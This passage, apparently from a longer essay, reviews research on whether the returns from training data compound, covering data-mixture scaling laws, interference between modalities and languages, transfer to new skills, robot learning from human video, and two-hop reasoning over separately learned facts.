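Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models to test their predictions. For each of three benchmarks, they built one mixture that was good according to the formula and one that was bad. For HumanEval, the good mixture was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the bad one was 50% books and 40% encyclopedias. In both, the other domains got 2% each. A third mixture gave seven domains equal shares. The numbers below are losses on the correct answers, so lower is better. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

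| Benchmark | Parameters | Equal shares | Predicted good | Predicted bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The good mixture beat the bad one every time. This is a success for the formula, because the 52 models it was fitted to had no mixtures like these, and mathematics made up at most a few percent of the data in any of them. But the equal mixture beat the good one on IFEval at the smaller size, and the bad mixture beat the equal one on GSM8K at the larger size.

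The experiment also doesn't test complementarity. The researchers chose the mixtures using only the first-order terms, and nobody trained a model on mathematics alone or code alone for comparison. The result would look the same if mathematics and code each helped with programming independently.

The study's main weakness is that the training mixtures of its 52 models differ in few ways. About 95% of the variation lies along two directions, one set mostly by the amount of code and the other by the amounts of books, science and law, which tend to rise and fall together. That makes it hard to estimate a separate effect for each of the 28 pairs of sources. Hamidieh and colleagues describe their coefficients as associations and don't claim that they are causal. A refit on the 30 models whose mixtures varied under control still found the pairing of question-and-answer sites with web text, with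 a coefficient of +2.52.

### Images, sound and text

Code, mathematics and science share an alphabet and many words. Images and sound share much less with text, which makes them a harder test of whether sources help each other. Counting pairs of sources also requires a definition of a separate source. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats two datasets as different modalities if a model trained on the first has more than three times its usual perplexity on the second. The paper uses this test to select seven modalities: text, code, speech, images, images with captions, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of symbols.

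They trained models on each modality and on seven pairs, in more than 250 experiments. Then they described the loss from training on a pair with this formula:

L(both) = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^a + B/D^b

C is the most that the two modalities can gain from what they share. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between them, which shrinks as the model size N and the combined data D grow. The separate losses come from two models, each as large as the joint one. The modalities interfere when competition adds more loss than C and help each other when it adds less. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the added loss equals C the competition barrier.

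The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. C is set to 0.10, the penalty from competition halves each time the model grows tenfold, and the data term is left out.

| Parameters | Cost of competition | Net benefit of training together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1 trillion | 0.025 | +0.075 |

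Combining the same two datasets reduces performance in a small model but improves it in a large one, so testing only small models would wrongly suggest that combining them is a mistake. But each tenfold increase in model size improves the effect of combining them by half as much as the previous one, and the net benefit can never exceed 0.10.

For speech and text, the fitted formula predicted a barrier at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the largest crossed the barrier as predicted. This is impressive because they had fitted the formula to models with no more than 6.7 billion parameters. But they didn't test the barriers predicted for other pairs.

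Competition between modalities also appeared during training. In one run, a model with 2.7 billion parameters stopped improving on speech for about 15,000 steps while its average loss over both modalities kept falling. Larger models had fewer of these pauses.

### A formula for three modalities

Newer results are less encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained 268 models on text, images and sound. The models had 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 billion tokens. They were mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Developers often choose this design for multimodal models, partly because they hope it will limit interference.

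Their scaling law changes the two familiar terms in three ways. Other modalities can raise or lower the value of each token, they reduce the number of parameters available to the modality being measured, and repeated data loses value. The table shows what the fitted coefficients imply when two modalities each make up half of the training tokens.

| Modality measured | Trained alongside | Value of each token | Effective share of parameters |
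|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Images | Text | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Sound | Images | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Sound | Text | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Text | Sound | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Images | Sound | 1.07 | 0.66 |

Images interfere badly with sound, and text and images interfere with each other. The small gains from adding sound in the last two rows are unreliable, because the coefficients changed a lot when Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law to parts of their data. They conclude that sound neither helps nor hurts text or images, but this applies only to the value of each token. In their formula, any other modality, including sound, also takes up room in the model.

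The loss of capacity is also better established than the effect on token value. When the researchers removed the token-value terms and refitted the law, its average error didn't increase, although its largest error rose from 2.16% to 2.61%. Removing the capacity terms increased the average error by 38%. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from the modalities having to share the model's parameters. The expert sub-networks didn't prevent this, since all three modalities used the same experts in nearly the same proportions.

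A single figure for images also combines two opposite effects. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for understanding images (predicting a caption from a picture) and generating them (predicting a picture from a caption), and found that text helped understanding (+0.40) but hurt generation (−0.72). The same training mixture may therefore help a model answer questions about photographs but interfere with its ability to generate images.

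Repeated images and sound lose value faster than repeated text did in Muennighoff's experiments. A second pass over the same images is worth 63% as much as new images, a third 23% and a fifth 3%. For sound, the third pass is worth 43% and the fifth 14%. In one comparison, five passes over 5 billion sound tokens helped about as much as one pass over 10 billion.

Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that more than two passes are rarely worth the computation, but their own worked example can call for more. In it, a developer has 15 trillion text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and 500 billion sound tokens, and can train on 15 trillion tokens in total. If all three modalities matter equally, the best mixture under the formula leaves more than 5 trillion text tokens unused and goes through the images 2.6 times and the sound 5.3 times. Repeating the sound that often adds little, but so would training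 on more text instead.

The law predicted the losses of three larger or differently trained models to within 2.6% in eight cases out of nine. Most of the loss is a floor that training can't reduce, so these percentages understate the error in the rest. For text in the largest model, an error of 2.5% of the total loss was about 12% of the loss above the floor.

The coefficients also depend on how researchers turn images and sound into tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues estimated a data exponent of 0.13 for images, while Khandelwal and colleagues estimated 0.51. Halving the data term takes about 200 times as much data at the first exponent and about 4 times as much at the second. Estimates of how images affect other sources probably vary just as much between systems.

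### Adding languages

Adding languages to the mixture comes closer to testing for compounding, because researchers can add dozens of similar sources. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training runs on web text in more than 400 languages, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers measured transfer between two languages by first training a model on 42 billion tokens of one language. They then measured how many tokens a model trained on an even mixture of that language and another needed to reach the same loss on the first language. If it needs 84 billion, half of them in the first language, the second language neither helps nor hurts, and if it needs fewer, the second language helps. They measured 80 of the 1,444 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other signals in the training runs.

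Related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian or Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other most. Sharing a writing system mattered more than belonging to the same family. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (the correlation was −0.11).

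In Longpre's scaling law, even languages that help each other are mostly substitutes. The law counts a token of Spanish as a fraction of a token of Portuguese and adds the two to get effective data. Since returns to effective data diminish, the more Spanish a model has been trained on, the less it gains from more Portuguese. The law predicts well for language mixtures it was not fitted to (R² of 0.82, against 0.66 without accounting for which other languages are present). Positive transfer can therefore be large and useful while working against compounding.

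One experiment supports this reading. A model trained first on many languages and then on just one did better at first than a model trained on that language from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and then pulled ahead. Longpre and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

They also estimated the cost of adding more languages. With K languages in equal amounts, their formula for the loss on each one is

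L = E + A × K^0.11/N^a + B × K^(−0.04)/D^b

where D is the amount of data in that language. The first exponent is positive, so each added language makes the model's limited size more of a problem. The second is negative, so each added language slightly reduces the data that the others need. From these, Longpre and colleagues calculated how much a developer must spend to add languages without making any existing one worse. The table applies their result to a developer who starts with one language and quadruples the number three times.

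| Languages | Model size | Data per language | Total data | Computation | Computation per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 7.5 | 14.7 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 2.7 | 0.32 | 20.6 | 56 | 0.88 |

When a model learns 64 languages instead of one, transfer between them greatly reduces the data each language needs. But the model has to be 2.7 times as large, so computation per language falls by only 12%. If we count each language as a unit of capability, returns to computation are almost constant.

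This is the closest thing to a measured sequence of sources, but it is limited. Text in different languages covers much of the same material, so the sequence contains little new knowledge, and the loss on each language doesn't show whether the model can do anything new by combining them. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for code, mathematics, science and images, and the result could be better or worse.

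### Does interference shrink as models grow?

Sources in a training mixture mostly strengthen one another. Longpre and colleagues compared multilingual models with single-language models of the same size and found that the extra loss from adding languages shrank as the models grew. More data also reduced this loss, but less than a larger model did. In Aghajanyan's models, speech and text data competed at small sizes but helped each other at 30 billion parameters.

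In Khandelwal's formula, the penalty for mixing sound with other data shrinks as the model grows but never disappears. Sound that makes up a tenth of the training data benefits from only about 19% of the parameters, whatever the size of the model. This makes the part of the loss due to model size 73% higher than it would be in a model trained only on sound. But that part, and the penalty with it, falls by about half each time the model grows tenfold.

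Some interference depends on the data, and a larger model may not remove it. When Hamidieh and colleagues refitted their formula using only models with at least a billion parameters, the 13 largest domain coefficients all kept their signs. Some of these were negative, such as the coefficient for encyclopedias on a test of everyday common sense. Larger models also lost more from repeated images. For the smallest models, two passes over 5 billion image tokens worked about as well as one pass over 10 billion, but two passes fell further behind as the models grew.

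If interference keeps shrinking as models grow, a source that hurt a small model could become worth adding to a larger one. Gains from new sources might then rise for a while, but the cause would be the larger model.

Once interference is gone, further gains from combining sources depend on whether something like Aghajanyan's C exists. Khandelwal and colleagues deliberately left it out of their formula, arguing that a model with unlimited text and unlimited size would predict text as well as possible, so adding images couldn't improve it. That seems right for tests that involve one kind of data at a time. They accept that a constant gain could appear when a test combines two modalities, such as a photograph and its caption, because each carries information about the other.

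## Does a more broadly trained model need less data for its next skill?

To test for compounding, researchers can teach a model k skills and then count how many examples it needs to reach a fixed standard on one more. If returns compound, that count keeps falling as k grows. This test is more direct than mixture experiments, which measure what several data sources add when a model trains on all of them together.

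If the first skill takes 100,000 examples, the second half as many, the third a third as many, and so on, then ten skills take 293,000 examples, a hundred take 519,000 and a thousand take 749,000. Each additional 230,000 or so examples therefore multiplies the number of skills by ten. But in Baxter's theory, each skill also needs some examples of its own. If that number is 1,000, a thousand skills take 1.75 million examples, and beyond that the number of skills grows roughly linearly with the data.

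A model can need fewer examples because it starts out with part of the new skill or because it learns more from each example. Suppose the target score is 80. A narrowly trained model starts at 0 and reaches the target after 1,000 examples, while a broadly trained one starts at 70 and reaches it after 200. The broad model needs a fifth of the data, but each example raises its score by only 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.08 for the narrow one. The old and new data are therefore substitutes here, even though the broad model needs fewer examples. The number of examples per skill matters for forecasting how many skills a developer can add, but judging whether new data sources become more valuable also requires knowing the gain per example.

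### From English to Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early version of this test in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained some models only on Python code, and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. For one model with 40 million parameters, trained on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was worth about 1,000 times that much Python.

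When Python data was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

effective data transferred = c × F^α × N^β

F is the number of characters of Python, N is the number of parameters, and c, α and β are fitted constants. After pretraining on text, c was 19,000 and α was 0.18. After pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, c was 210,000 and α was 0.096. β was 0.38 in both cases. The table applies the formula to a model with 100 million parameters.

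| Python seen (characters) | Effective data transferred, text only | Effective data transferred, text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 170 million | 700 million |
| 1 million | 250 million | 870 million |
| 10 million | 380 million | 1.1 billion |

With 100,000 characters of Python, the model that had already seen other programming languages does as well as if it had trained on 700 million. By the same formula, a model pretrained only on text would need roughly 110 million characters of Python to match it, about a thousand times as many. Although this estimate extrapolates beyond the fitted data, broader training can clearly reduce the data needed for a related skill by a large factor.

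The other half of the compounding hypothesis has less support. Ten times as much Python multiplies the effective data by about 1.5 for a model first trained on text alone, but by only 1.25 for one first trained on text and other code. The more broadly trained model gains less because it has already learned much of what it would get from Python, as with related languages in Longpre's experiments. Hernandez and colleagues also found that adding other programming languages raised the effective data about tenfold when there were no Python examples, which was less than they had expected. They concluded that training on Python itself is much better than training on related programming languages.

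Pretraining could also hurt performance. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models did better if they trained only on Python, and the pretrained ones couldn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times more Python than a model of that size could use. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest it might not happen in large models. They studied only one target, Python, and did not use reinforcement learning.

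A later formula for transfer has the floor built in. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) writes the loss on a new task in the form

L = E + (G + A/p^a)/f^b

where p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the number of examples of the new task, and the other letters are constants. More pretraining shrinks A/p^a towards zero but leaves G alone. If G is a tenth of G + A and b is 0.5, no amount of pretraining can cut the examples needed by more than a factor of 100. Each new stretch of pretraining then saves less than the one before.

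### How many tasks it takes to learn to learn

A trained model can sometimes learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how many tasks a model must train on before it can learn unfamiliar tasks this way.

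Each task is a hidden rule that multiplies eight numbers by eight fixed weights and adds up the results, with some noise. The prompt gives up to 16 worked examples, and the model has to predict the next answer. The researchers varied the number of different rules in the training data, and could also vary how many examples of each rule the model saw. Because the problem is simple, they could compare the model with the best possible method for the rules in its training data and with the best one for any rule of this kind.

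- With up to about 64 rules, the model behaved as if no others existed. It did very well on the rules it knew and badly on new ones.
- Between about 1,000 and 16,000 rules, it did better on new ones, but extra training on the same rules pushed it back towards the ones it knew.
- Beyond a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, extra training on the same rules made it better at new ones too, and it came close to the best general method.

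The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the rule, from about 16,000 rules when each had 8 weights to about 65,000 when each had 32. This is a modest increase, given how quickly the number of possible rules grows as weights are added.

This result favours diversity over quantity. Below the threshold, more data of the same kind reduced the model's ability to learn new tasks, while above it more data increased that ability. The improvement has a limit, because finding eight unknown weights generally takes eight examples even without noise. A model that already uses the best general method therefore has nothing more to gain from a hundred thousand extra rules. Returns in the experiment increased for a while and then reached a ceiling, much like those for the fourth digit in Ma and Narayanan's task. The result is also hard to apply to language because, as Raventós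 and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

### Robots learning from human video

Robotics offers a better test, because robot data is scarce and developers want a cheaper substitute. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot could learn from video recorded by people wearing cameras. Their model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. For each of four tasks, the robot data covered something similar, but the new element appeared only in three to five hours of human video.

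| Task | New element, shown only by people | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

These scores come from a model with the company's full pretraining. The researchers then repeated the comparison with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data. The human video didn't help at 0% or 25%, but it clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and it helped even more when the pretraining also included data from other kinds of robot.

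This is close to the four-model comparison described earlier, with little or much varied robot data and with or without human video. The two kinds of data were strongly complementary. On egg sorting, more varied pretraining did almost nothing for the model that saw only robot data, since that data included no egg sorting, but it sharply improved the model that also saw the video. The same few hours of video were more valuable to a model with more varied pretraining. A head start from pretraining can't explain this gain, because the extra pretraining alone didn't make the robot-only model better at sorting.

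Kareer and colleagues think this happens because varied pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot footage similarly. When they plotted the model's internal representations, the two kinds of footage formed separate clusters after little pretraining and overlapping clusters after varied pretraining. A model that represents a hand and a gripper similarly can apply what it learns about one to the other.

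However, the amount of robot data grew along with its variety, so this experiment, unlike that of Raventós and colleagues, can't separate their effects. The tests cover only four tasks, all close to something in the robot data. On the dresser task, the video didn't help, and may have hurt, until pretraining passed the halfway mark. The researchers expect transfer to keep improving with more varied data, but they tested too few levels of pretraining to distinguish a steady rise from a single threshold.

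*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) reversed the design by fixing the robot data and varying the human video. Using two types of model, it increased the video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. On real-robot data, the error in predicting how far the wrist moves fell by 20% for one type and 19% for the other. That is roughly a tenth for each tenfold increase in video, so returns per hour diminish steeply. Predictions of finger movement and wrist rotation did not consistently improve.

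Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose by 5 to 6 percentage points. With 240 attempts per model, that is about 13 extra successes, which could well be chance. So a robot seems to learn from human video where to put its hand much better than what to do with its fingers. When a data source transfers only part of a skill, the model still needs other data to learn the rest.

The variety of the training data also mattered. Training on a single source of human video gave errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as training on a similar number of hours from several sources. Yuan and colleagues caution that robot supervision also differed between the two conditions, so variety may explain only part of the gap.

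### Reinforcement learning in unfamiliar environments

In reinforcement learning, variety in training comes from environments, which set tasks and mark the model's attempts. Developers now build many of them. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three different things that people call "environment scaling": more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with different rules. Only the last tests whether a model can adapt to unfamiliar rules. According to the paper, agents trained in a few fixed environments often collapse when the rules change.

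For *RLVE* (2025), Zeng, Ivison and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand for tasks such as sorting lists, finding integrals and solving Sudoku. Each environment can generate unlimited problems and make them harder as the model improves. The researchers trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 held-out environments. All four models did better when trained on larger sets. Since even one environment never runs out of problems, the gain must come from variety.

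Variety also helped a model that had stopped improving. Zeng and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already received over 20,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. Training it for another 1,100 chip-hours on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 on its original data raised it by 0.49. A new kind of data can therefore improve a model far more than additional data of the old kind, but we would also expect this if returns to each source diminish and the sources never interact.

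It doesn't show that the hundredth environment adds more than the tenth. The sets grew by 3, then 12, then 240 environments. Even if every step had improved the score equally, each environment in the last step would have added, on average, only an eightieth as much as each one in the first.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns from training models with more simulated services, such as shops and travel sites. The gain from 50 to 75 services was larger than the gain from 75 to 85. But the first increase added 25 services and the second only 10, so the gain per service may not have fallen.

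Other experiments find that variety usually helps, though by modest amounts. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. *From Word to World* (2025) trained models to predict how simulated worlds respond to actions. Training on several worlds together generally sped up learning, which is the effect compounding requires. The exception was that a separately trained model did better on a world that had an unusual structure and made up little of the mixture.

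In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents* (2026), agents with 3 billion parameters gained an average of 3.32 points in unfamiliar environments after reinforcement learning, and agents with 7 billion gained 3.44. Some agents got worse. The larger size made almost no difference to how far the training carried over, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Buying skills one at a time

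The strongest case against compounding comes from what developers spend on data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that models have improved mainly because developers have added more and better data, and that models have made little progress in learning from less. He cites job advertisements in which companies that sell training data seek specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. The model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

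People need far less data than AI models do. Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. A leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 200 trillion would be a million times the human total. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says self-driving car companies have needed at least 1,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of prior physical experience.

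The million-fold gap is evidence about the total data a model needs. A model could start with enormous needs and still need less data for each new skill than for the last. The claim about hundreds of experts is more relevant, because it concerns models that have already read most of the web. If broad training meant that new skills needed little data, developers shouldn't have to hire so many people to teach document formatting.

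But spending is an imperfect measure of how much data a model needs. Developers buy data for skills that models don't learn from their other training, so the skills they do learn that way never appear in the job advertisements. Developers may also be paying for higher standards, since getting a task right 99% of the time takes more training than getting it right half the time. And total spending could rise even as the cost per skill falls, if developers are training models in more skills. Patel's evidence shows that the cost per skill is still high, but he gives no figures for how it has changed, so we can't tell whether it is falling.

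### Could bigger models close the gap?

Patel disputes the argument that the gap will close as models grow because larger models learn more from the same data. He uses the Chinchilla law, which adds the loss from having a small model to the loss from having too little data. He calculates that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed to reach the same loss only about tenfold.

Patel's tenfold saving in data is about right, judging by the figures given earlier. Chinchilla's reducible loss consisted of 0.08 for model size and 0.075 for data. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears, so the data term could rise to 0.155 without making the model worse, which would take about a seventh of the data. Smaller data exponents give larger savings, up to about 18-fold at an exponent of 0.24 if the two terms are equal. Videau's formula doesn't change these savings, because it raises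 the sum of the two terms to a power, and that sum would still have to stay the same.

However, the calculation is about learning from scratch. For a new skill after pretraining, Hernandez and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size helped about as much as a hundredfold increase in Python data. Their formula puts no limit on this benefit, so it can't hold forever, and they fitted it to models far smaller than today's. Still, a larger model seems to save much more data on a new skill than in training from scratch, and the tenfold limit doesn't apply to new skills.

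### Evolution, the senses and the prompt

Another reply is that the comparison with people is unfair, because evolution trained the human brain for billions of years before birth. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store anything like a trained network. It holds about 3 gigabytes, only 1% or 2% of which codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards, and that the brain does the equivalent of training its parameters during life.

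That answer is a partial concession, because if evolution found a better way of learning, then a long earlier process did reduce the data needed for every later skill. This shows that such savings are possible, but not that training a neural network on more text, code and video would lead it to a similar way of learning. Patel's other response is stronger. He says that even if pretraining is the equivalent of evolution, a pretrained model apparently needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

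The word count also leaves out what people see, hear and touch, which Patel puts at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Including those tokens would narrow the gap to perhaps a thousandfold. He doubts that they explain human intelligence, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This seems a good argument that no single sense is essential, but a weaker one that people could do without experience of the physical world, since nobody grows up lacking every sense.

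The best reply to Patel may be in-context learning, which he doesn't discuss. A model that reads the manual for an obscure program and then uses the program has learned something from a few thousand tokens. Hernandez and colleagues roughly estimated that, for a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) pretrained on text, 300 characters of Python in the prompt would multiply the effective data by 2.8, equivalent to several hundred million extra characters of training. They call the estimate speculative because it extends their formula to much larger models and far less data, and treats examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them.

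The same calculation supports compounding less strongly than it first appears. When the model had been pretrained on other programming languages as well as text, the 300 characters multiplied its effective data by only 1.7, because it already knew more before it saw them. In-context learning is also temporary. The model loses the skill when the session ends unless a developer trains it on that skill, and a prompt has limited room for examples.

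### Why inefficient learning can still pay

Patel doesn't think poor learning makes AI uneconomic. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would reach retirement age long before finishing, and even a trained programmer can work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading with an enormous amount of computation, and the developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a skill costs $50 million and customers use it in a billion sessions, the training adds five cents to the cost of each.

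This explains why developers keep buying data, but it isn't a compounding return. If every skill costs $50 million, ten times the money buys ten times the skills, and progress speeds up only if spending does. Buying data for each skill also works best for common tasks. A skill that customers use in ten thousand sessions would have to bring in $5,000 per session to cover its cost, so developers would leave rare skills untaught unless models could learn them cheaply from what they already know.

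### Is the reach of training widening?

The dispute is therefore about how far a model's skills extend beyond its training tasks, and whether that distance grows. It might grow as training becomes more varied, until models learn most new tasks from a handful of examples, or it might level off. Or it might depend only on how well the model predicted text in pretraining, in which case adding varied tasks later wouldn't extend it.

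The evidence is fairly clear that pretraining loss alone doesn't determine how well a model handles new tasks. Zeng and colleagues started each comparison from the same pretrained model, and it still did better on unfamiliar environments when it had trained on more environments. In Raventós's experiment, the models that did best on new rules didn't have the lowest possible loss on their training rules. Below the threshold, more training lowered that loss but made the models worse at new rules.

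It is harder to tell whether the benefit of broader training keeps growing or levels off. In Kareer and colleagues' robot experiments, transfer increased with the variety of the training data over the range tested, and Zeng's results show the same up to 256 environments. Raventós's model improved until it matched the best possible method, so it could not improve further. None of these experiments measured how the number of examples a model needed to reach a fixed standard changed as it learned more skills, so they can't show whether each additional skill saved more or less data than the one before.

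The new skills were also similar to the old ones. Zeng's 50 test environments came from the same hand-written collection as the training ones, and the robot that learned to sort eggs had already learned to pack them. Tripuraneni's theory predicts that a new skill will need less data whenever the earlier tasks are varied enough to cover what it requires. A stronger test would use a less similar skill, such as drafting contracts after training on puzzles and code. Developers are best placed to run it because they know how many expert examples each skill has taken, but they rarely publish those numbers.

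## Can a model join facts it learned from separate sources?

Returns to training data might also compound because each new source adds conclusions that follow only from combining it with earlier ones. For this to happen, models must be able to combine the facts themselves.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can join separately learned facts, using invented people and places. In one example, some training texts include the fact that Russ is married to Hay, and others that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Answering it requires both facts, and Hay, who links them, is called the "bridge entity".

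A model can join the two facts in its weights (its parameters) or in writing. To join them in its weights, it has to answer "Showing" immediately. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the lower layers have to retrieve Hay from the mention of Russ so that the higher layers can retrieve Showing from Hay. To join the facts in writing, the model first writes "Russ is married to Hay". Hay's name is then part of the text it reads, so the second fact is as easy to recall as if someone had asked where Hay was born.

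When a model joins facts by writing out its reasoning, it uses extra computation for every question, and it does this only when something prompts it. If it joined the facts in its weights instead, it could use the conclusions anywhere, perhaps even while learning from the next source, which would be closer to compounding.

### Answering in one step

Early evidence that models can join facts in their weights was mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looked for internal signs that the models had retrieved the singer, Stevie Wonder. For some types of question, they found a pathway joining the two facts in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step (here, retrieving the singer). Larger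 models were better at the first step but not at the second.

A model can also answer correctly without joining the facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly guess the United States because her name often appears near the country's.

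Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their facts. They created 693 chains like the one from Russ to Showing. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-step question and its answer, so that models could learn the skill. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models, the largest of which was GPT-4o, on about 30 paraphrases of each question. The models recalled the separate facts. They answered most of the unseen two-step questions correctly when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

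The researchers tried two fixes on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and neither worked. They forced the model to store the first fact in lower layers than the second, and they trained it to represent the bridge entity internally.

Results were better when the two facts appeared in the same document, but this may not count as joining, because the model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing if both occur in one text.

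In a more informative version of the experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that involved real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-step questions, such as who created her favourite language. The model correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts alone and about 65% of questions about the real facts alone (for example, who created Scala). If it always joined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 64% of the two-step questions correctly. It answered about 20% correctly, so it could join facts this way but did so less than a third as often as possible.

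### Why the second step fails

Balesni and colleagues suspected that training teaches a model to produce Hay as an answer, while the second step needs Hay as a starting point. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found strong evidence for this. Shi taught three models false facts about real people, such as a new country of citizenship, and then asked questions such as who that country's head of state is. The models could repeat the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, such as the head of state.

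The table shows how often the models answered 213 two-step questions correctly without written reasoning. The first column of results is for the original facts, which the models had learned in pretraining.

| Model | Original facts | New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | New fact, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

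After ordinary fine-tuning, a model could name the new country, but its middle layers still represented the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" much as before. When Shi replaced only that representation with the model's own representation of the new country, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. So the second step still worked, but the model had been applying it to the old country.

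Shi's method adds a term to the training loss that pulls the phrase's representation towards the new country's. Without using any two-step examples, the models trained this way joined new facts more often than they had joined their original ones. This suggests that the failure comes from how fine-tuning stores facts and a better training method could fix much of it.

But Shi taught each model only a small change at a time, the new country was always one the model already knew a lot about, and the method requires specifying in advance which relation will link the facts. Pretraining teaches a huge number of facts at once, without labelling the relations that link them. Teaching the new facts also interfered with what the models already knew. After ordinary fine-tuning, they could still answer only 26% to 42% of the questions about similar facts that they had previously answered correctly, compared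 with 46% to 66% after Shi's method.

Models can also fail to join two facts in a single step when both are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall either one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts that gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33%. After training on a trillion tokens, only the transformers (the standard design) with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that lead when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that models tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting statements.

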